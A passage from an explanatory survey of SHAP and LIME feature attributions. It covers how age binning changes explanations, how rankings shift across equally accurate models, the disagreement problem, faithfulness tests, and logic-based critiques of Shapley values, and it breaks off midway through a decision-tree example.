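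The example also shows that their principle is slightly too strict. If a model only added up its on/off features, a linear surrogate could fit it exactly, and every row would contain the same scores. So if two surrogates differ only in how they count the patterns, and there is no sampling error, a difference between their scores proves that some of the model's features interact, though it doesn't show which ranking is better.

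### One model, two ways of recording age

Data engineers often replace exact ages with age bands before they train or run a model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured how this changes SHAP and LIME explanations when the model stays fixed. The model was a random forest of 200 trees that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel divided ages into three, five or ten bins, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal-width bins, for example, every age below about 41 became 29.2. Patel then explained the same 120 predictions using the original ages and each of the six binned versions.

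To account for sampling noise, Patel reran each method on the original ages with different random seeds and compared the change from binning with the changes between runs. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that binning changed the score for age more than a rerun did. A change counts as large if it exceeds 95% of the changes between reruns.

| Age bins | SHAP change relative to reruns | LIME change relative to reruns | People whose predicted class changed | People with a large SHAP change but the same class |
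|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 45% |

Binning changed the SHAP score for age by more than rerun noise in all six versions, but the LIME weight in only two. The forest's accuracy hardly changed. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it separates high earners from the rest, was 0.914 with exact ages and at least 0.909 with bins. Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed that the attributions had changed.

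"Large" here means large compared with noise, and KernelSHAP had very little noise, so even small changes counted as large. With three bins of equal width, the median change in the score for age was about 0.02 on the probability scale. With ten bins of equal numbers it was 0.0009, which is too small to matter to an applicant or loan officer. The order of the features barely changed, and for the typical person the top three stayed the same in every version. The study is therefore a warning mainly for people who use the sizes of the scores, and much less for people who only want a shortlist of features.

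Patel also proved that KernelSHAP was working correctly. The method mixes a person's values with those of people in the reference data, and binning the ages after the mixing gives the same inputs as binning them before. The new scores are therefore exactly what KernelSHAP would return for the unchanged forest if the person and everyone in the reference data had a binned age. Both the input and the baseline have changed, so the old and new scores measure different things.

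LIME has no such equivalence, because it samples from the original ages and fits a straight line to a model whose output now moves in steps. Patel gave the raw and binned runs the same random draws but used different draws for the reruns, so a ratio of 0.1 shows only that binning had a small effect relative to LIME's noise. LIME's low ratios are therefore not evidence of robustness. Someone comparing one ordinary LIME explanation from each version could not have told the effect from chance. LIME's reported fit did not reveal the effect either, as its median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545.

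Comparing the methods with each other was harder because the SHAP scores were in units of probability, while the LIME weights were slopes per standard deviation of the feature. Patel divided each score by the total size of all the scores in its list, and on that scale SHAP's score for age moved between 3 and 14 times as much as LIME's. Patel points out that this makes the numbers comparable in size but not equivalent. Because of local accuracy, a change in the prediction must change at least one SHAP score, while in LIME the surrogate's constant term can absorb it. That difference could explain the gap, but so could the stepped ages or LIME's extra noise, and the experiment cannot separate the three.

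Patel had to switch off LIME's default binning, which would have made the test still less clear by putting age in bins even in the "raw" version. The numbers come from one feature, one dataset and one type of model, and there is no reason to expect the same ratios elsewhere.

### Different models that predict equally well

People also compare attributions from different models, to find out which features matter in general or to check an explanation after retraining. These attributions may not be comparable even when the settings match, because the models can differ in ways that accuracy does not measure.

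Correlated features are a common cause. If two features are always equal, as in the duplicated-feature example, a model that uses only the first, a model that uses only the second and a model that uses their average make the same predictions on all real data. Interventional SHAP gives all the credit to the first feature for the first model, all of it to the second feature for the second model, and half to each for the third. Each attribution is correct for its own model. Real features are seldom exact copies, but if two carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either with almost no loss of accuracy. The existence of many different models with about the same accuracy is called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

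Salih and colleagues encountered this with their four heart-attack models, which they trained and tested on data from 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank health study. The models had comparable accuracy, but in the SHAP rankings of their features, body mass index came last in the decision tree and the logistic regression, seventh in a support vector machine and third in LightGBM, a gradient-boosting model. (Salih and colleagues also write that the top three features were the same in every model, which cannot be right if body mass index was third in one and last in two.) In the LIME explanations for one person, body mass index and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation counted towards a heart-attack prediction in LightGBM and against one in the other three models.

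They repeated the exercise on a survey of 500 airline passengers, with 22 features and four models that predicted whether a passenger was satisfied. Travel class was the top feature in two models, in-flight wifi in a third and online boarding in the fourth. Seat comfort ranked fourth in two models and sixteenth in the other two. This comparison is less well controlled because one model was right 91% of the time and the others between 84% and 86%.

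An attribution must depend on the model to be useful as an explanation of it, although Salih and colleagues present this dependence as a pitfall of both methods. In the LIME example, the four models gave the person different probabilities of a heart attack, so there were four predictions to explain. The pitfall is to read any one of the lists as a finding about heart attacks. The study also doesn't establish how much of the variation comes from correlated features, because the four types of model differ in whether they can represent curves and interactions.

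Their remedy starts with a stability score. They remove a model's top feature, retrain the model, measure how far the remaining features move in the ranking, and repeat. LightGBM had the most stable ranking on the airline data (0.231, where lower is better) and the decision tree had the least stable (0.445). They then use a related procedure to reorder the list to account for correlations between features, which moved ease of online booking from fifteenth place to fifth. This may help a researcher who is free to choose among models, but it is less useful for explaining a model already in use, because the reordered list depends on how other models behave after features are removed.

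### The Attribution Impossibility

Rankings can conflict even between models of the same type. Training often involves random steps, such as choosing which examples each tree will see, so the same program can produce a different model from the same data each time it runs. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a limit on what any ranking of features can achieve in this situation. They consider three properties.

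- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties. (Some papers use "completeness" for local accuracy, which is a different property.)

The theorem assumes that for some pair of features, j and k, j is more important in one possible model and k is more important in another. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say j. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j first for the model in which k is more important, so it is not faithful to that model. Therefore, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the computer proof assistant Lean. The proof does not depend on SHAP or any other particular way of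 measuring importance.

If two correlated features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any good model produces an equally accurate model with the two features' importances exchanged. A training procedure with no built-in preference is equally likely to produce either version, so which feature ranks higher is a matter of chance. High correlation alone does not make two features interchangeable, because one may still be clearly more useful than the other.

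Caraker and colleagues tested this with 50 gradient-boosted models trained on a breast cancer dataset, ranking features by their average absolute SHAP values. Two measures of the size of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Their order differed in 48% of the comparisons between two models, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. Another pair of features, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order only 2% of the time.

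In this test, each model also had its own split of the data into training and test sets, which added to the apparent instability. With the training and test sets fixed, the number of pairs that swapped more than a tenth of the time fell from 162 to 102 out of 435. Sampling error in SHAP was a smaller factor. When the team reran KernelSHAP on a single neural network with new reference samples, 11% of the pairs were unstable, compared with 87% across 20 separately trained networks. The team found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets it tested.

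These results are about importance averaged over many predictions, but the proof also works for a single prediction. If the applicant's income matters more than debt in one model and less in another equally good model, no fixed ranking can be faithful to both.

Conditional SHAP, which shares credit among correlated features, does not remove the problem in general. Caraker and colleagues argue that the swapping argument also applies to conditional scores if two features have equal effects and play symmetrical roles. Their experiments used the SHAP package's interventional mode, so they do not test this directly. But conditional scores can be too close for their order to matter. Suppose a model f = x₁ ignores a second feature, x₂, and both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance. At the input (1, 1), with a correlation of ρ, the conditional scores are 1 − ρ/2 for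 x₁ and ρ/2 for x₂. At a correlation of 0.98, they are 0.51 and 0.49. An equally accurate model that used x₂ instead would reverse them, and a count of changed rankings would include this as a conflict even though the two scores are nearly equal.

The theorem's limit is also easy to avoid for anyone who wants to explain one particular model, because the ranking only has to be faithful to that model, not to others the bank might have trained instead. Stability across those models matters to someone who wants to draw conclusions about the data or about what the training procedure tends to produce.

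### What an average over models describes

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these values across the models. Interchangeable features get nearly equal scores, and the analyst reports them as tied.

The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. Let Δ be the gap between two features' average importance, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next. Averaging over M models shrinks the standard deviation to σ/√M. To get the order wrong no more than 5% of the time, one needs about

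M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

models, where 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. Caraker and colleagues suggest at least 25 models as a rule. For worst perimeter and worst area, however, Δ/σ was about 0.15, which calls for 120. Averages of 25 models still disagreed about that pair 30% of the time. The paper reports no disagreement for averages of 50, but since there were only 50 models to draw from, this was probably automatic.

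If we compute ordinary signed SHAP scores for 25 models' predictions for the same case, using the same reference data and output, each feature's average score is exactly its SHAP value in a combined model that averages the 25 predictions. This holds because adding games together also adds their Shapley values. If the bank made its decisions with that combined model, the averaged list would explain them.

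DASH averages absolute values, so this result does not apply to it. Suppose alcohol consumption has a score of +0.2 for a patient in one model and −0.2 in another. Its score in the combined model is 0, because the two effects cancel out, but the average absolute score is 0.2. That average measures how strongly a typical model from this training procedure relies on alcohol, in either direction. It isn't an attribution for either model or for the two combined.

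Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining a model from explaining a population of models, and say DASH does the second. They also stress that DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged. Their discussion of lending shows how easily the two purposes merge. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. If income and debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated, the reason SHAP ranks first may depend on the random seed, so they suggest that the notice name both as joint main factors.

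This could be false for one applicant. Suppose the bank's model uses income but not the debt-to-income ratio, while an equally accurate model that the bank never used does the reverse. For her prediction, income scores −0.20 and the ratio 0 in the bank's model, and these scores are swapped in the other model. Both features average −0.10, so the notice would name both. If she then found a mistake in her recorded debts, correcting it would change her ratio but not the bank's prediction, as she could have learned from a list based on the bank's model alone.

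Caraker and colleagues reply to this kind of objection by measuring how much information is lost when features are reported as tied. Five interchangeable features can be ranked in 120 orders, so reporting a tie discards log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits. They argue that this information was unreliable because another training run would have produced a different order. That is a good reason for a scientist to ignore the order, but the applicant's prediction came from only one of those runs. For people debugging a model in use, the paper recommends reporting that model's own SHAP values, with a warning that retraining may change the order.

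## How often the methods disagree and whether faithfulness tests can decide

SHAP and LIME can give different scores for the same prediction without either being wrong, but a user who has both sets of scores still has to decide what to do with them. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in a 2022 preprint, revised and published in a journal in 2024. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had met the problem in their work. Of the 25, 24 said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, so they did not count scores of −0.20 and −0.12 for the same feature as a disagreement. They looked instead at whether the two lists had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

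### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose that two methods explain the same rejected application, with these invented scores:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt −0.20 | Debt −0.12 |
| 2 | Income −0.10 | Income +0.08 |
| 3 | Age +0.06 | Savings +0.05 |
| 4 | Job tenure +0.04 | Age +0.03 |
| 5 | Savings +0.02 | Job tenure +0.01 |

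Features are ranked by the absolute value of their scores. Four of the measures use only the top k features, and k is 4 here.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both lists | 3 of 4, or 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | Those that also have the same rank | 2 of 4, or 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same sign | 2 of 4, or 0.50 |
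| Signed rank agreement | Shared top features with the same rank and sign | 1 of 4, or 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the ranks of all five features, from −1 to 1 | 0.70 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that both lists put in the same order | 8 of 10, or 0.80 |

The applicant would care most about income, which counts against her in one list and for her in the other. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement miss this conflict because they ignore signs.

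Krishna and colleagues called a disagreement non-trivial if a share-based measure fell below 0.75 or the rank correlation fell below 0.50. By that standard, three of the six measures here show a disagreement. But the feature agreement of 0.75 is the lowest possible, since any two sets of four features chosen from five have at least three in common. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated lists would score.

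### The original measurements

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use the model's gradient on two tabular datasets (COMPAS, with seven features, and a German credit dataset, with twenty), a collection of news texts and a set of photographs. For the methods that rely on random samples, they increased the number of samples until the scores settled, so sampling noise should account for little of their results.

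In the journal version, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions for a neural network trained on COMPAS, compared with 10 in the preprint. A negative correlation means that features near the top of one list tend to be near the bottom of the other. These were the worst cases, not averages. Feature agreement was higher, but it used the top five of seven features, and two unrelated top-five lists would share 3.6 features on average.

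The methods disagreed more about text. Krishna and colleagues compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical news item. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, but this is a strict measure, since two random orderings of 44 words would match in only about one place in 44. So the rankings were very different but not necessarily unrelated. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27 and KernelSHAP's was 0.11.

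For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same few regions of each picture and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and the same sign for 92% of the top features. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Disagreement therefore depends heavily on which methods one compares and how finely they divide the input.

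According to Sarpong and Commey, the study found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. They doubt that all of this disagreement is a problem, because a plain gradient and a KernelSHAP score are different quantities and it would be strange if they agreed.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies also find better agreement on coarse questions than on detailed ones. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a model of default risk from 32,581 loan applications and ranked its features with SHAP and with LIME. The two top tens shared eight features, but two random top tens from the model's 17 input columns would share about six. The methods agreed less on the order. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was 0.43, so they put more than a quarter of the feature pairs in opposite orders. Some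 of the difference may come from sampling, because the SHAP ranking used 100 applicants and the LIME ranking used 50.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) used sleep recordings to compare a gradient-based version of SHAP with DeepLIFT, which traces a prediction back through a network's layers. The methods agreed very strongly on which sensor channels mattered most overall, but correlated only weakly on which moments mattered within most channels. A doctor deciding which seconds of a recording to look at could therefore get different answers from the two methods.

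*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP and two gradient methods to a small network that predicted the sentiment of film reviews from 116 features found inside a language model. The rank correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

Even repeated runs of one method don't agree perfectly. When Patel reran each method on the same income predictions, the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Any comparison between single runs of SHAP and LIME includes this run-to-run variation.

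These studies use different measures, and most compare rankings averaged over many inputs, while Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of single predictions. The studies confirm that disagreement is still common but can't show whether it has become more or less common.

### Whether agreement is evidence

Han and colleagues (2022) explained much of the disagreement by showing that LIME, KernelSHAP and the common gradient methods all approximate the model with a linear function in a neighbourhood of the input, but define that neighbourhood and penalise errors differently. If the model is linear across all of these neighbourhoods, the approximations agree once their different units are accounted for. If it is not, each method fits a different part of the model's behaviour. Han and colleagues also proved that no method can be the best approximation in every neighbourhood. They advised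 deciding which neighbourhood matters and then choosing the method that fits the model best there.

Another response is to change the model so that its explanations agree. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks for accuracy while penalising them when two gradient methods gave poorly correlated scores for the same input. The methods were the plain gradient at the input and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path to the input. The penalty combined the correlation between the raw scores with the correlation between their ranks, because two lists of scores can do well on one and badly on the other.

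On a dataset of California house prices, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96% on new data. It also rose for methods not used in the training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. The networks lost some accuracy, less than two percentage points in an example with electricity data, but still did better than a linear model on all three datasets.

Schwarzschild and colleagues anticipated a simple explanation for the gain. If the gradient at every input equals the average gradient on the way there, the function is nearly linear. Their penalty therefore pushes the network towards a shape on which most attribution methods agree anyway. This may well be useful, since a nearly linear model is easier to explain. But it does not make explanations of the original network more accurate, because the penalty produces a different network. Schwarzschild and colleagues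 wrote that consensus does not inherently make a model more interpretable, and recommended it as a sanity check that makes the choice of method matter less.

*XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool for comparing explanations visually. In its case study with German credit data, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME showed similar patterns for features such as loan duration and amount. *XALIGN* treats this agreement as evidence that the patterns are not artefacts of one technique, but not as proof that the relationships are correct or causal.

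Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods are more independent. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their agreement is closer to repeating a measurement than to checking it with a different method. LIME differs more, but the usual versions of LIME and KernelSHAP both run the model on combinations of values that no real applicant has. If the model behaves oddly on those inputs, both methods could be wrong in the same way. Agreement does rule out some problems that affect only one method, such as a badly chosen kernel width in LIME, but it can't rule out errors that the methods share.

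### How data scientists chose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions, chosen because the explanations differed a lot. In 68% of the responses, the participant said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

Participants who saw a disagreement could pick one of the explanations or answer "it depends", and they answered "it depends" 38% of the time. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the least popular gradient method in 7%. In 33% of responses, participants gave reasons about the method in general, such as its theory or how recent its paper was, which made these the most common reasons. In 32%, they said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23%, that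 LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking an explanation against the model.

According to the paper's conclusion, 86% of respondents either used ad hoc rules to resolve disagreements or were unsure how to resolve them. That figure comes from the 14 people who had met disagreements in their own work and described how they dealt with them. Seven relied on a favourite method or a rule of thumb, and five had no clear approach. The 14 were not a random sample of data scientists, and even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%.

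The remaining two said they would try to measure which explanation was more faithful to the model. This is the obvious response to the disagreement problem, and researchers have put a lot of work into it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does with a particular input, and plausible if it seems right to the reader. It can be either one without the other. LIME correctly found that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" to label a message atheist, even though that is an implausible reason. Someone choosing between explanations by intuition would have preferred one that listed religious words, and would have missed the fault in the classifier.

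Lundberg and Lee's paper on SHAP includes a user study that is easy to mistake for a test of faithfulness. They described simple models to people online and asked them to divide the credit for an output. In one task, three men earned a joint profit, in dollars, equal to their highest quiz score. They scored 5, 4 and 0, so the profit was $5, and 52 people said how much of it was due to each man. In the other task, 30 people divided the credit for a sickness score that was higher with one symptom than with two. Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers were much closer to SHAP's than to LIME's or DeepLIFT's.

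For the quiz, Shapley's formula gives 3 dollars to the first man, 2 to the second and nothing to the third. Many people would think this fair, but the profit would still have been 5 dollars without the second man, so an equally accurate account could give him nothing. Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. This is a sensible standard for plausibility, and the participants knew how the models worked, so their judgement was better informed than a guess. But it measures what people consider a reasonable division of credit, not what the model does.

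### Tests against known features

One way to test faithfulness is to explain a model whose important features are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced LIME. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs using at most ten words per review. LIME treated these models as black boxes. On average, its explanations included over 90% of the words a model had used, compared with about a fifth for explanations made of randomly chosen words.

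This is evidence that LIME can find what a model relies on, but the test was fairly easy. It measured only whether the right words appeared, not whether their weights had the right sign, size or order. The models also had to be simple enough for Ribeiro and colleagues to know which words mattered, and people mainly use LIME on more complex models. A method that passes this test on a logistic regression with ten words could still fail on a network in which thousands of words interact.

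Some researchers avoid simple models by building a known rule into the data, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested LIME on a random forest. But if an explanation highlights features outside that rule, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may have learned a different rule that works just as well. The test can't settle which, because the researchers know the rule they built into the data but not the one the model learned.

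Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) developed LEAF, a broader set of tests for LIME and SHAP that don't require a known answer. They reported unstable explanations, programs that lacked their promised theoretical properties, and explanations for the wrong label. The last fault is serious and can arise when the surrogate and the model fall on opposite sides of a threshold. If a bank's model gives an applicant a 0.45 chance of repaying and the surrogate gives her 0.55, the weights explain an approval she didn't get. LEAF can catch this error, but an explanation that avoids it may still credit the wrong features.

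### Tests that delete features

Deletion tests work on any model. The tester picks the features with the largest scores, replaces their values, for example with averages, and runs the model again. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change a lot. In a related test, the tester replaces features one at a time and measures how well the changes in the prediction correlate with the scores.

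In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, a much simpler method. They used 32 datasets and three types of model, and grouped the results into ten bands by model accuracy. The table covers inputs that all three models classified correctly.

| Method | Correlation test, range of band averages (higher is better) | Ordered deletion, range of band averages (lower is better) |
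|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

Feature ablation easily scores highest on the correlation test, but its score mainly reflects how similar the method and the test are. Ablation replaces each feature with its average and measures how much the output changes, which is almost exactly what the test does. Pereira and colleagues point out this overlap. KernelSHAP scores lower because it does not measure the effect of removing one feature.

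The two tests also rank LIME and KernelSHAP differently. KernelSHAP did better on the correlation test in all ten bands, while LIME did slightly better on ordered deletion in eight of the ten. The differences on ordered deletion were tiny, which suggests that this test barely distinguished between the methods. LIME's poor results may partly reflect its settings, since Pereira and colleagues used only 200 perturbed copies and a narrow kernel.

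A deeper fault of deletion tests is that replacing several features at once often creates an input unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response to it may be meaningless. A fall in the prediction could mean that the features mattered or that the input no longer made sense. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* calls this a fundamental limitation of such tests for images. It describes a deliberately wrong heat map, Fake-CAM, that scored better than leading methods on several standard measures.

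### Tests that retrain the model

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is meant to address the problem of strange inputs. The tester removes the features that an explanation ranks highest from every example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model is trained on inputs with features missing, so such inputs are no longer unfamiliar when it is tested. Hooker and colleagues introduced the test for image classifiers and found that several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

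But ROAR no longer tests the original model. It measures whether the removed features carry information that the remaining features lack. In the duplicated-feature example, the original model uses only x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy. If the tester removes x₁ and retrains, the new model uses x₂ and loses no accuracy, so x₁ would count as unimportant under ROAR even though the original model depended on it.

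### When the tests disagree

Krishna and colleagues called conflicts between explanations the "disagreement problem", and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* applies that term to the faithfulness tests. According to its abstract, users have so many measures to choose from that they are unsure how to proceed.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a large benchmark, found that faithfulness measures often rank explanation methods differently. The ranks of occlusion, a method that covers parts of an image in turn, varied across measures at least as much as random ranks would, within statistical error. But measures that delete pixels step by step tended to agree with one another, as did measures that correlate scores with the model's output.

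Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three well-known measures can each prefer a different explanation from the others. Two of them apply to a short list of reasons. Sufficiency keeps only the listed features, and the prediction should barely fall. Comprehensiveness deletes the listed features, and the prediction should fall a lot. The third, infidelity, applies to the scores themselves:

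infidelity = average of [ (sum of the deleted features' scores) − (fall in the prediction) ]²

It takes this form when every perturbation switches features off. The tester chooses which deletions to average over, and a lower average is better.

An invented example shows how these measures can conflict. A lending model starts from a repayment chance of 0.1. It adds 0.6 if the applicant has a guarantor, savings or both, and 0.2 for a steady job. An applicant with all three gets 0.9. Compared with a baseline applicant who has none of them, SHAP gives 0.3 to the guarantor, 0.3 to the savings and 0.2 to the job. Feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time, gives 0 to both the guarantor and the savings, and 0.2 to the job. The first two rows of the table test each method's top feature, which is the guarantor (tied with savings) for SHAP and the job for ablation.

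| Test | SHAP | Ablation | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0.6 | SHAP |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0 | 0.2 | Ablation |
| Infidelity, deleting one feature at a time | 0.06 | 0 | Ablation |
| Infidelity, all seven possible deletions | 0.05 | 0.10 | SHAP |

The two lists differ even though neither contains a mistake and the example has no noise or strange input. The guarantor is a good reason for the prediction in the sense that a guarantor alone would raise the applicant's chance to 0.7, but a poor one in the sense that losing the guarantor would change nothing while she has savings. The last two rows use the same formula but differ because one covers only the loss of a single feature, while the other also covers the loss of several together.

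Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Testing an explanation requires deciding what it claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Tests differ in these choices, so their results can conflict even if none of them is a bad measurement.

### Checking the tests themselves

Some tests are bad, however, and experiments can show which. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six measures scored them worse. Infidelity did not penalise explanations whose attribution scores had been shuffled. Complexity and sparseness, two measures that reward short or concentrated explanations, gave the damaged versions better scores than the intact ones. This second result is less surprising, since neither measure takes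 the model into account, but it is a good reason not to assume that a short or concentrated explanation is accurate.

Their own test is whether they can rebuild a model's predictions from its explanations. For SHAP, they make a curve for each feature, such as income, by sorting many people's scores for that feature by its value and averaging them in up to 20 groups. To predict the model's output for a new person, they read one value off each curve and add the values up. In the version of LIME they used, each weight is a slope, so they first multiply it by the difference between the person's value for that feature and the average.

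Across 13 real datasets, 9 artificial ones and four families of models, the best method depended on whether the features were related. When the features were independent, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies. Selbæk and Hammer had proved that these plots give the best possible additive summary in that case. On real data with related features, SHAP did best. Selbæk and Hammer also applied the averaging step directly to the model's predictions, without any explanation. This did worse than every explanation method, so SHAP's success does not come from the averaging alone.

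This is better evidence for SHAP than a deletion test would be, because nobody has to decide what value should replace a deleted feature and the new inputs are real. But it evaluates a whole collection of explanations together. Averaging the scores of everyone with a similar income removes details specific to each applicant, and adding up the curves leaves out interactions. A method could therefore do well on this test and still give a misleading list for a particular applicant.

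*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares explanations across models that predict about equally well. It checks whether the explanations are consistent with how sensitive the models are to changes in their features. LIME and SHAP each failed this check in about 14% of the cases where it applied. A second check applies only when models have different top features. LIME got a perfect score on it because it named the same top feature for almost every model, which left almost nothing to check. For SHAP, the second check applied in 10 to 12% of cases.

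### Choosing a test for a particular claim

Faithfulness tests can't establish whether SHAP or LIME is more faithful in general, but they can settle narrower questions. If the bank tells the applicant that her debt lowered her chance compared with the average applicant, the test should use the average applicant as its baseline, and exact SHAP scores pass it by construction. If the bank tells her that she would have been approved with half the debt, someone should check by running the model with her debt halved, which doesn't require ranking the explanation methods.

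Shanklin and colleagues worked through a real case of this kind, in which a US bank proposed choosing the reasons for its legally required rejection notices by their Shapley contributions relative to a baseline. The law supported some of the choices in this procedure, but not all, since it requires the stated reasons to be the ones the model acted on and governs what a notice may contain. The mathematics of Shapley values can't justify a choice that the law and the purpose of the notice leave open, so the bank has to give some other reason for it.

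## Whether a larger SHAP value means a more important feature

Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that the feature with the largest absolute SHAP value may not be the one that mattered most to the prediction, even when the values are exact. People usually read SHAP lists as if it were. The argument relies on a definition of importance taken from logic.

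### Sufficient sets and relevant features

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor or savings, so f = x₁ OR x₂. (The bank examples in this section are invented.) An applicant has a guarantor but no savings, so her input is (1, 0). Her guarantor is enough for approval, which makes {x₁} a minimal sufficient set. It is the only one, because {x₁, x₂} is not minimal and {x₂} is not sufficient. Savings are in no minimal sufficient set, so they are irrelevant to her approval.

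The argument against SHAP has six steps.

1. An explanation of a prediction should name features that are enough to guarantee it.
2. It should name no more than it needs. Otherwise one could explain every prediction by listing all the features.
3. A feature that appears in no such explanation is unimportant for the prediction.
4. SHAP values are meant to measure importance, and a value of zero is meant to indicate none.
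5. Irrelevant features should therefore score zero, relevant features should not, and no irrelevant feature should rank above a relevant one.
6. Exact SHAP values break all three of these rules.

For the third step, Huang and Marques-Silva added in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that, if changed, would alter the prediction. Irrelevant features are therefore never needed to keep a prediction or to change it. For the fourth step, they cite a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko stated that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" would be assigned a contribution of zero.

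### The smallest counterexample

If the four possible inputs to the guarantor model are equally likely, the value function gives these figures for the applicant:

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| Has a guarantor | 1 |
| Has no savings | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 |

Averaging over the two possible orders gives the SHAP values:

guarantor: ½ · [(1 − 3/4) + (1 − 1/2)] = 3/8

savings: ½ · [(1/2 − 3/4) + (1 − 1)] = −1/8

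Savings get a non-zero score although they are irrelevant. Correlated data are not to blame, because the two features are independent here.

A relevant feature can also score zero. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva describe a model whose output equals x₂ when x₃ is 1 and x₁ when x₃ is 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so all three features are relevant. The SHAP values are 0.125 for x₁, 0.375 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. Learning that x₃ is 1 raises the expected output by 0.25 if only x₂ is known and lowers it by 0.25 if only x₁ is known, and these effects cancel.

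### An irrelevant feature in first place

In the first example, the guarantor still ranks above savings, so a reader who wanted only the order would not be misled. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) gave a decision tree with four yes-or-no features for which the order of the SHAP values is wrong too. In the bank's terms, a program flags an application for a phone call if the application arrived online and exactly one of three required documents is missing. One applicant applies online with all three documents, so the program does not flag her.

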